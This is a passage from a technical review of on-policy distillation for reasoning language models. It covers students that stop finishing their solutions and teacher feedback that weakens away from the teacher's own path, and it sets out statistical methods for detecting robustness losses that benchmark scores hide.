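| Student | Finished | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 36.6% |
| SFT | 76% | 48.1% |
| On-policy distillation | 63% | 40.2% |
| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 62% | 42.2% |

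The last row is the most informative. The SFT student had learned to finish more of its solutions, but on-policy distillation returned it to roughly its original completion rate. During the first five training steps, 79% of its solutions ended on their own, compared with only 54% during steps 21 to 40. The network is the same before and after this stage, so the extra training must have caused the drop.

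The same method worked well on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, where the teacher finished 99% of its solutions. On-policy students trained on 300 questions scored 82.6%, close to the 84.0% of SFT students trained on 3,000.

Yang and colleagues then raised the geometry limit to 4,096 tokens without retraining the students. The SFT students' unfinished solutions fell from 120 to 50 out of 500, while the on-policy students' fell only from 186 to 168. The accuracy gap between the two groups grew from 7.6 to 10.8 points. Testing at the short limit therefore underestimates how far behind the on-policy students are, much as short limits hid the damage in Kaur and colleagues' self-distilled models.

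### Separating unfinished solutions from wrong ones

At the original limit, the on-policy students scored 7.9 points lower than the SFT students. To measure how much of this gap came from unfinished solutions, Yang and colleagues grouped the test problems by which student had finished them. Any difference in score comes from the missing answer if only one student finished a problem, and from whether the answers were correct if both did.

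| Who finished | Problems (average) | On-policy score minus SFT score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the SFT student | 95 | −8.8 points |
| Only the on-policy student | 29 | +2.2 points |
| Both | 285 | −1.4 points |
| Neither | 91 | 0 |

The first two rows add up to −6.6 points, so unfinished solutions explain most of the gap. Errors in finished solutions account for only 1.4 points. (The rows sum to −8.0 instead of −7.9 because of rounding.)

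Accuracy on finished solutions alone is misleading because the two groups of students finished different problems. In the runs with 100 training problems, the on-policy students were right on 61% to 69% of the problems they finished, and the SFT students on 52% to 57%. But the SFT students finished about 102 problems that the on-policy students didn't, and got only about 30 of them right. These hard problems lowered the SFT average and weren't counted in the on-policy one, so the gap isn't evidence that the on-policy students reason better and just run out of tokens.

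On the 287 problems that both finished, the on-policy students' lead shrinks to about three correct answers, or one percentage point, so most of their apparent advantage was a selection effect. With 900 training problems, they were 2.4 points behind on the problems both finished, although that difference could be chance. With 300 training problems, they kept a 4.3-point lead on such problems, so selection may not explain everything.

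### Why the teacher's feedback did not help the student stop

SFT lets developers discard the teacher's bad solutions, an advantage here that has little to do with who writes the solutions. Most of the benefit of this filtering came from removing unfinished solutions. When Yang and colleagues trained SFT students on all of the teacher's first attempts, the share of finished solutions dropped from 76% to 69%. When they kept every attempt that reached an answer, right or wrong, the share recovered to 74%, and accuracy was 47.3%, within a point of the original SFT students.

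An on-policy student has no such filter and learns from whatever the teacher would do next. Yang and colleagues tried computing the loss only on solutions that the student had finished, but completion stayed at 64%. Switching to forward KL, sampling at a lower temperature and giving every solution equal weight did not help either. Under reverse KL, a student that rarely stops gets only a weak push towards stopping, for the reason worked out above for "3". Forward KL removes that weakness but still didn't restore completion, which suggests that the weak push was not the only cause.

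The teacher then took over from the on-policy student. It finished 34% of the time when it started from the first 256 tokens of a solution that the student had failed to finish. When it started where the student had run out of tokens, with 512 more to use, it finished 3% of the time. It finished 90% of the time from the first 256 tokens of solutions that the student did finish. The problems that the student left unfinished are probably harder than the ones it finished, so the gap between 34% and 90% can't be attributed entirely to the student's text.

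In a second, more direct measurement, the teacher's probability of ending the answer stayed below 0.1% at every position in the solutions that hit the limit. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would therefore keep writing at those positions. DAgger's guarantee is strong only if the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, and this teacher usually can't.

In one test, the teacher finished 18% of the untrained student's unfinished solutions with its normal prompt, but only 7% when the prompt also included the correct answer. With the answer, it went back to check earlier steps more often, and in one case it restarted after rejecting its own calculation as wrong.

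There are other ways for text-only models to lose the ability to stop. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tracked the share of training responses in which the model finished its reasoning before a limit of 7,168 tokens. For a 4-billion-parameter student, this share fell from 61.7% in the first five steps to 21.1% in the next five. On-policy distillation kept the stops that led to a correct answer and suppressed the others. This student had often stopped on wrong answers, so few stops were left.

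*When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) found that response lengths can drift from the teacher's when the student and teacher mark the end of a response with different tokens. The loss treats the student's marker as an error and trains the student not to use it. Counting both markers as the same action during training brought response lengths back to the teacher's level, but accepting both only during generation did not.

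A student can have this problem even as its benchmark score rises. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), the student Intern-S2-Preview improved modestly on its tasks while more of its responses repeated themselves or reached the token limit. Developers can catch this early by tracking the share of unfinished responses along with accuracy.

### How guidance weakens away from the teacher's path

In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) used a geometry task that makes the distance between student and teacher easy to see, but the experiment can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar prefix from the difficulty of the problem. A point moves across a plane for up to 50 steps, with a little random noise added to each move. They trained the teacher by RL to reach one target and the student to reach another, then used on-policy distillation to redirect the student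 to the teacher's target. The angle between the two targets, from 30° to 90°, set how much the policies initially disagreed.

Suppose the student and teacher start at the same point and move in straight lines at the same speed. After each travels a distance $d$, they are $2d\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, where $\theta$ is the angle between the directions to their targets. After 10 units of travel, the gap is 5.2 units at 30° and 14.1 units at 90°. At any angle, the student's first few steps are close to the teacher's route, but its later steps can be in places the teacher seldom visited in training. The teacher's network still outputs a preferred move there, but that move may be poor because the teacher had little training in those places.

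Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of using this feedback. In the token-level version, which most of the systems described here use, the update for each step depends only on the teacher's feedback at that step. The sequence-level version also adds the feedback from all later steps, on the reasoning that an early move affects what follows. At 30° and 45°, both versions led the student to the teacher's target. At 60° and above, only the token-level version stayed stable.

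They explain this with a simple noise model. If the error in the teacher's feedback at step $k$ is random, independent of the other errors, and has a standard deviation of $\delta k$, then the mean squared error in the sequence-level signal for step $t$ is

$$\delta^2\sum_{k=t}^{T}k^2 .$$

For the first of 50 steps, this is $42{,}925\,\delta^2$, compared with $\delta^2$ for the token-level signal. Unreliable feedback from the end of the run outweighs the reliable feedback from the beginning. The growth rate is an assumption, but the sequence-level version worked in another test where Zhang and colleagues used an optimal teacher, so the length of the run alone was not the problem.

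Language models show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that teacher and student disagreed more at later positions in the student's answers to 500 mathematics problems. They also trained students on only one tenth of each answer. Training on an early or middle tenth helped the most, while training on one of the last tenths could leave the student worse than before.

In *O$^2$PD* (2026), a teacher that solves 85.8% of MATH-500 on its own continued answers begun by a student that solves 73.8%. The teacher became less accurate as the student's part of the answer got longer. Some decline is unavoidable, because a teacher that takes over at the very end can only inherit the student's result. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separated the student's correct and incorrect attempts, and found that the teacher's accuracy on the incorrect ones fell markedly as the student's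 part got longer.

A teacher may also continue in the style of the text it is given, even when that conflicts with its instructions. Piskorz and colleagues instructed a teacher to reason in Spanish and distilled it into students that normally reason in English. Nearly all the students switched to Spanish, except those trained on-policy with reverse KL. They attribute this to the teacher still assigning a reasonable probability to English continuations of a half-written English answer. Here that kept an unwanted habit out of the student, but the same behavior is harmful when the teacher continues an endless geometry solution.

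One response is to train only on the beginning of each answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5B R1 student on answers cut off at 10% of the maximum length. It averaged 53.3% on three mathematics contests, compared with 54.8% for full-length training, and training took 5.3 hours instead of 29.7. With another pair of models, the shortened version scored slightly higher (74.1% against 73.0%).

In a harder navigation task with an obstacle, students trained on the first 10% or 20% of the route never reached the target. Students trained on the first 25% reached it 93% of the time, and those that started with a short section and gradually extended to the full route reached it 100% of the time. Cutting the rollout removes the noisy late feedback, but also any guidance about late states. Students trained on mathematics seem to need little of that guidance, perhaps because they learn the teacher's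 general way of reasoning from the opening. The contest scores don't measure how such a student behaves when something goes wrong late in an answer.

*Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) changes the teacher instead. It uses RL before distillation to train the teacher to reach correct answers from prefixes written by the student, and leaves the distillation itself unchanged. Yang and colleagues did not run a similar experiment, which would train a teacher to finish the geometry solutions that their student abandoned. If students distilled from that teacher finished their solutions, it would confirm that the original teacher's feedback had caused students to abandon them.

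## How to detect a robustness loss that the benchmark score hides

Most of the studies above changed only one condition or compared the student with only one other model. A developer who still has the student model from before distillation can learn more by testing it, the teacher and the distilled student on the same problems, first in the nominal condition and then with changed prompts and rollout conditions.

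### A grid of models and conditions

Let $A(m,c)$ be the accuracy of model $m$ in condition $c$, with $c=0$ for the nominal condition. In these symbols, the robustness loss of student $S$ relative to a comparison model $M$ is

$$L = \big[A(S,0)-A(S,c)\big]-\big[A(M,0)-A(M,c)\big]$$

In this made-up example, three models answer the same 500 problems in three conditions.

| Condition | Teacher | Student before distillation | Student after distillation |
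|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 84% | 60% | 80% |
| Reworded prompt | 81% | 57% | 70% |
| Temperature 0 | 82% | 48% | 67% |

Rewording costs the distilled student 10 points and the other two models 3 points each, so the student's robustness loss is 7 points relative to either of them. At temperature 0, its loss relative to the teacher is 11 points. But the student already fell by 12 points before distillation and falls by 13 now, which leaves only 1 point for the training run to explain. A developer who tested only the teacher and the finished student would see the larger loss at temperature 0 and blame distillation for the wrong problem. (A fourth column would hold the matched student that had the same training without a teacher.)

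Measuring a drop in accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy, rather than in percentage points, can change the result. At temperature 0, the student lost 20% of its correct answers before distillation and 16% after, so it became slightly more robust in relative terms. Publishing the raw accuracies lets readers calculate both measures.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contains a small grid of this kind for three Qwen3 models before and after 100 steps of self-distillation. The lower temperature was 0.7 for the Instruct model and 0.6 for the other two.

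| Model | Lower temperature, before → after | Temperature 1, before → after | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.0% → 35.3% | 38.1% → 36.7% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.5% → 50.0% | 49.2% → 48.8% | 1.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.4% → 65.8% | 76.0% → 66.8% | −0.3 points |

The first two models gained slightly at the lower temperature and lost slightly at temperature 1. The third lost more than 9 points at both temperatures, so distillation clearly harmed it without making it more sensitive to temperature.

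Testing only one kind of change can miss a robustness loss. In *LoOPSD* (2026), another form of self-distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 42.4% to 79.6% at temperature 0 and from 41.7% to 77.0% at temperature 1, so the gain evidently holds when the temperature changes. But the models had only 400 tokens for their reasoning, which favours a student that has learned to be brief. Kaur and colleagues found that such gains can turn into losses at a longer limit. The teacher also needs testing in every condition, because its accuracy depends on temperature too, as *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found for DeepScaleR-1.5B.

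### How large a difference chance can produce

The standard error of a score is the typical size of its chance error. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent problems, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points with 30 problems, the number in one year's AIME, and 1.8 points with 500.

A robustness loss combines four scores. If they are independent and similar in size, their variances add, so the loss has twice the standard error of a single score, which is 14.6 points with 30 problems and 3.6 with 500. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so even a 25-point loss on AIME could be chance. The 7-point loss from rewording in the made-up grid could also be chance, because its standard error by this method is 4.1 points.

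This method ignores that every model answered the same problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference for each problem and then the standard error of those differences. Suppose the rewording made the distilled student fail 60 problems it had solved and solve 10 it had failed, while the earlier model lost 35 and gained 20. The falls are still 10 points and 3 points. But because most results didn't change, the standard error of the 7-point difference between the falls shrinks to 2.2 points if the changes in the two models are unrelated. The difference is then more than three standard errors from zero.

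Asking for several answers to each problem also helps. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model's varying answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over several answers reduces only the prediction noise, while pairing removes much of the data noise. For two typical models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these estimates:

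| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, several answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, several answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The percentages in the Qwen3 comparison above are consistent with a test of 120 problems with eight answers each. If so, prediction noise alone could give each robustness loss a standard error of up to about 3 points, so the losses of 2.8 and 1.9 points may well be due to chance.

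Extra answers and rewordings don't count as extra problems. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) tested robot policies on 10,030 variants of 40 basic tasks. Treating each task, rather than each variant, as the independent unit made the confidence intervals 1.8 to 3.7 times as wide. Likewise, five rewordings of each of the 30 AIME problems still count as only 30 independent problems. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles pairing and this kind of grouping.

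A large grid also produces false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one is 64%, so it's best to choose one or two main comparisons in advance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also checks the whole procedure by comparing two samples from the same model. For the grid, comparing two batches of one student's answers as if they came from different models should show a loss close to zero. The procedure should also give a clear result on a known case, such as the 1.5B R1 student and its RL-trained sibling at low temperatures.

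### Problems chosen because the model solved them

Robustness tests often start with problems that the model has already solved, because it can't get worse at problems it always fails. But if a problem qualifies after one successful attempt, the model will fail some of these problems on the next attempt even when nothing has changed.

Suppose a model's chance of success, $q$, varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems in a benchmark. The model solves half of them on the first attempt. On a second attempt under the same conditions, it solves only two thirds of those again, because some of the first successes were lucky. In general, this share is $\mathbb{E}[q^2]/\mathbb{E}[q]$. A researcher who reworded the prompt between the two attempts would see a third of the solved problems fail even if the rewording had no effect, and might blame the wording.

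Stricter selection reduces this error but doesn't remove it. If the researcher keeps only problems that the model solved in all eight attempts, a ninth attempt still fails 10% of the time in this example. Li and Goyal selected their shared problems this way to measure recoverability. The error must have been smaller for at least some of the models they tested, since Qwen3-1.7B solved 98.4% of the problems even after an interruption.

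The remedy is to use one batch of answers to select problems, then generate new answers in both the unchanged and the changed condition. Luck in the first batch then doesn't affect the comparison.

Greedy decoding hides the error because a repeated attempt usually gives the same answer. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) used greedy decoding on 677 pairs of GSM8K problems that differed only in names or number formats. It counted a "flip" whenever a model solved the original but not the altered version. This count leaves out cases where a harmless edit changes a borderline answer from wrong to right. A model that gained as many correct answers as it lost would keep the same accuracy but could still have a high flip count.

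Counting flips in both directions still requires a baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 14.9% of them differently. Paraphrasing a single sentence instead changed 14.1% of the answers, and the gap between the two rates is small enough to be chance. In a related experiment, they resampled the unchanged prompt to see how often answers vary without any edit.

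Picking the worst of several conditions adds another bias. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that takes problems a model always solves in their original form, alters them in seven ways and labels each problem by its largest drop in accuracy. A drop of 25 points or more counts as fragile. A model that solves every version of a problem 90% of the time, with four attempts at each, has a 95% chance of failing at least once on the seven altered versions. One failure in four attempts is a 25-point drop, so the problem would be labeled fragile even though no altered version is harder for the model than the original.

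Ishraq and colleagues also found that whenever two of the four smaller models had labels for the same problem, the labels agreed (20 out of 20 pairs). Fragility therefore seems to depend partly on the problem, which is another reason to test every model on the same problems. On olympiad problems, the change that most often decided the label was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem. A model that misses the contradiction has failed to check the problem's premises, which is a different weakness from sensitivity to wording.

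### Settings that move a score on their own

Reasoning scores can change a lot even when the model and the problems stay the same. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured this in nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Each was an R1 student, a model trained further from one, or a model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning.

| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
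|---|---|
| Random seed | standard deviation of 5 to 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | up to 15 points |
| Share of probability from which the model samples | up to 8 points |
| Computing cluster | up to 8 points |
| Evaluation software | up to 4.5 points in the two models tested |

R1 influenced all nine models, so the results can't show whether distillation made them sensitive. However, the effect of an uncontrolled setting could easily be mistaken for a robustness loss, so the whole grid should run on the same hardware and software.

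Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. Over ten seeds, the 1.5B R1 student averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The standard error formula gives 8.3 points for a single run on 30 problems, so about 6.7 points must come from the choice of problems ($\sqrt{8.3^2-4.8^2}$). More seeds can't reduce that part, but it largely cancels out of a comparison between two conditions that use the same problems.

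Several published gains disappeared in repeat tests. The three OpenRS models were reported to gain 10 to 15 points from additional RL on the 1.5B R1 student, but when retested they scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, not significantly above the student. Gains from distillation held up better. OpenThinker-7B, which was trained on R1's reasoning, scored 18.2 points above its starting model on AIME 2024 and 18.7 points above it on AIME 2025.

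They suggest comparing models at each one's best temperature, which is fair for ranking abilities but removes the differences in sensitivity that the grid is meant to reveal. The grid should also include prompts with and without a chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's). Instruction-tuned models lost accuracy without their template, while some base models may do better without one. If the student started from a base model, testing only one format can make it look worse than it is, either before or after distillation.

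*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) confirms that single runs are unreliable. It repeats each combination of model, reasoning strategy and task 30 times. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the better of two strategies won only 77% of the paired runs. Results varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, so the greedy cells of the grid need repeated runs too.

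### Separating hard questions from awkward wording

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording of the prompt. They altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways meant to preserve the meaning, including typos, extra spaces, added quotation marks and paraphrases. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, then

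$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

The first term measures differences between questions and the second measures differences between versions of the same question.

Two models could each answer four questions in four wordings and get 8 of the 16 right. The first might solve two questions in every wording and the other two in none, while the second solves each question in two of its four wordings. Both have a total variance of 0.25, but it comes entirely from the questions in the first model and entirely from the wording in the second.

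Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models that Romanou and colleagues tested, and still more than a quarter in Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5, two of the leading models of late 2025. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

| Model, without worked examples in the prompt | Original accuracy | Average fall | Fall from typos and other word-level changes |
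|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 78.6% | 1.5 points | 3.2 points |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 4.0 points | 5.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 2.8 points | 4.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 2.1 points | 2.0 points |

GPT-5 lost more accuracy than Llama-3.1-8B, although its reasoning was set to a minimum and it had to answer with a single letter. Sensitivity to prompts is common even in strong models, so finding it in a student is no evidence that distillation caused it. Qwen3-8B learned from larger Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-32B, yet its accuracy fell less than Qwen3-32B's. (This assumes that the tests used the finished models and not the base versions.)

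The variance calculation can detect inconsistency that $L$ misses. If each new wording makes a student lose some correct answers and gain as many others, its average doesn't fall, but the second term rises. For a student that samples its answers, the calculation needs several answers per version and a third term for prediction noise. Otherwise, random variation between answers would look like sensitivity to wording.

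Testing one change at a time may also understate the effect of messy real prompts. Some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to about 45%, much more than either change alone.

### Banning the model's preferred words

A student may have learned only one way to express each step. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of weakness without changing the prompt. Whenever the model's most likely next token would start a new word, a program removes the $i$ most likely tokens, and the model takes the most likely one left. The program doesn't intervene within words, because doing so mostly produced garbled text and reduced accuracy to between 1% and 5%.

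Suppose the model gives "total" a probability of 60%, "sum" 15% and "answer" 7.5%. With $i=1$ it has to write "sum", and with $i=2$ it has to write "answer". The strength of the intervention is the base-2 logarithm of the preferred word's probability divided by the replacement's, which is 2 bits for "sum" and 3 bits for "answer".

The main measure is retention, the share of problems solved under ordinary greedy decoding that the model still solves under the ban. The table gives GSM8K results for base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

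| Model | Base, $i=1$ | Instruction-tuned, $i=1$ | Instruction-tuned, $i=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% | about 5% |

Instruction tuning helped greatly in three of the four families. Larger models also generally did better, and the tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B retained 93% at $i=1$. Retention is measured only on the problems each model solved itself, so the two versions of a model were not tested on the same set. The tuned versions probably solved some harder problems too, in which case the table understates their advantage.

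Kamijo and colleagues read 64 failures of the tuned Llama-3.1-8B and found few simple arithmetic slips. More often, the model either repeated a fragment until it ran out of tokens or never stated an answer.

On HumanEval, retention was zero for every model, except in one case where it was one problem out of 102. Python has no synonym for "return" or "def", so banning the preferred word breaks the program whether or not the model understands the task. In multiple-choice tests, the ban can remove the answer letter. The method is therefore informative only where different words could serve the same purpose.

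Kamijo and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, not teachers with students, so their results don't show how distillation affects retention. Running the test before and after distillation would show whether a student narrowed by reverse KL loses more under a ban.

For R1 students, the test would have to use sampling, because many of their greedy answers loop even without a ban. Kamijo and colleagues also ran the test with sampling and divided each model's accuracy under the ban by its ordinary accuracy. This ratio avoids the selection error because it uses all the problems. The tuned models kept their advantage at temperatures 0.7 and 1, again except for Llama-3.1-8B.

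### Agreement with the teacher as an alarm

The evidence suggests that the gap between student and teacher at each token is a poor warning signal of robustness loss, although a developer could monitor it with almost no extra computation because on-policy distillation already calculates it.

*DiffGate* (Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh, 2026) tested whether the average gap per token separates right answers from wrong ones, using a distilled Qwen3-1.7B student and a Qwen3-8B teacher. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a larger gap than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. AUROC was 0.50 and 0.49 on mathematics and 0.60 on programming.

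Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, sorted the tokens in 1,024 answers from a Qwen3-8B student by whether the final answer was right and by the gap between the probabilities that the student and its teacher, Qwen3-32B, gave each token. A token counted as low-divergence if the teacher's probability was roughly 0.55 to 1.65 times the student's.

| Share of all tokens | In right answers | In wrong answers |
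|---|---|---|
| Low divergence | 24.58% | 67.84% |
| High divergence | 1.61% | 5.96% |

Ma calls the largest category "agreement-on-failure". It is large partly because the student was only 36% accurate and its wrong answers were longer than its right ones. A more informative comparison is the share of low-divergence tokens, which was 94% in right answers and 92% in wrong ones. The teacher's agreement therefore barely helps predict whether an answer is right.

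The teacher's inability to solve some problems doesn't explain why low-divergence tokens are so common in wrong answers. On problems that the teacher had solved in all four attempts, the student's accuracy rose to 87% and agreement-on-failure fell to 14.76% of all tokens. But low-divergence tokens still made up about 94% of the tokens in right answers and 93% of those in wrong answers. After an early mistake, each later step can be a reasonable continuation of the text before it.

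Repetition can make the KL divergence between student and teacher misleading. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) took passages that a student had repeated in its own answers and varied the number of repetitions. After 16 repetitions, the divergence was 63 times smaller. When the teacher continued from the student's loops under greedy decoding, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. During on-policy distillation, the share of the student's answers with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. A developer who watched only the divergence could mistake these loops for successful imitation.

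Large gaps between student and teacher are still useful for deciding what to train on. When Yu and colleagues trained a student only on the 20% of positions where it differed most from the teacher, it reached 14.6% accuracy, compared with 7.2% when it was trained on the 60% where the two agreed most. But a small gap doesn't guarantee that the answer is right or that the student will perform well under changed conditions.

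### Which measurement catches which failure

The costs below are for one model and come on top of its nominal benchmark run.

| Failure | Measurement | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that loop at low temperature | Accuracy and loop counts at temperature 0 | One benchmark run, with many answers at full length |
| Sensitivity to wording | Accuracy and variance over several versions of each prompt | One run per version, plus a check that the meaning is unchanged |
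| Failure to return to the problem after an interruption | Recoverability, with the unchanged condition resampled | One partial run per interruption point and one new nominal run |
| Answers that never finish | Share of finished answers, with the score gap split by which model finished | Almost none at the original limit, one run at a longer limit |
| Dependence on one way of phrasing a step | Retention when the preferred words are banned | One run per value of $i$, with answers about 1.4 times as long at $i=1$, and access to the model's token scores |
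| Harm that appears only on unfamiliar problems | Accuracy on new problems with a generous token limit | One run and a supply of new problems |
| Drift away from the teacher's probabilities | KL divergence on the student's answers | One pass of the teacher over each answer |

With four answers per problem, the made-up grid of three models, three conditions and 500 problems requires 18,000 answers, or 180 million tokens at 10,000 tokens per answer. Counting loops and unfinished responses in answers the developer already has takes the least compute, so it is a good place to start. If the budget doesn't cover the full grid, dropping conditions is better than dropping problems, because 30 problems are too few to detect most of the losses described here.
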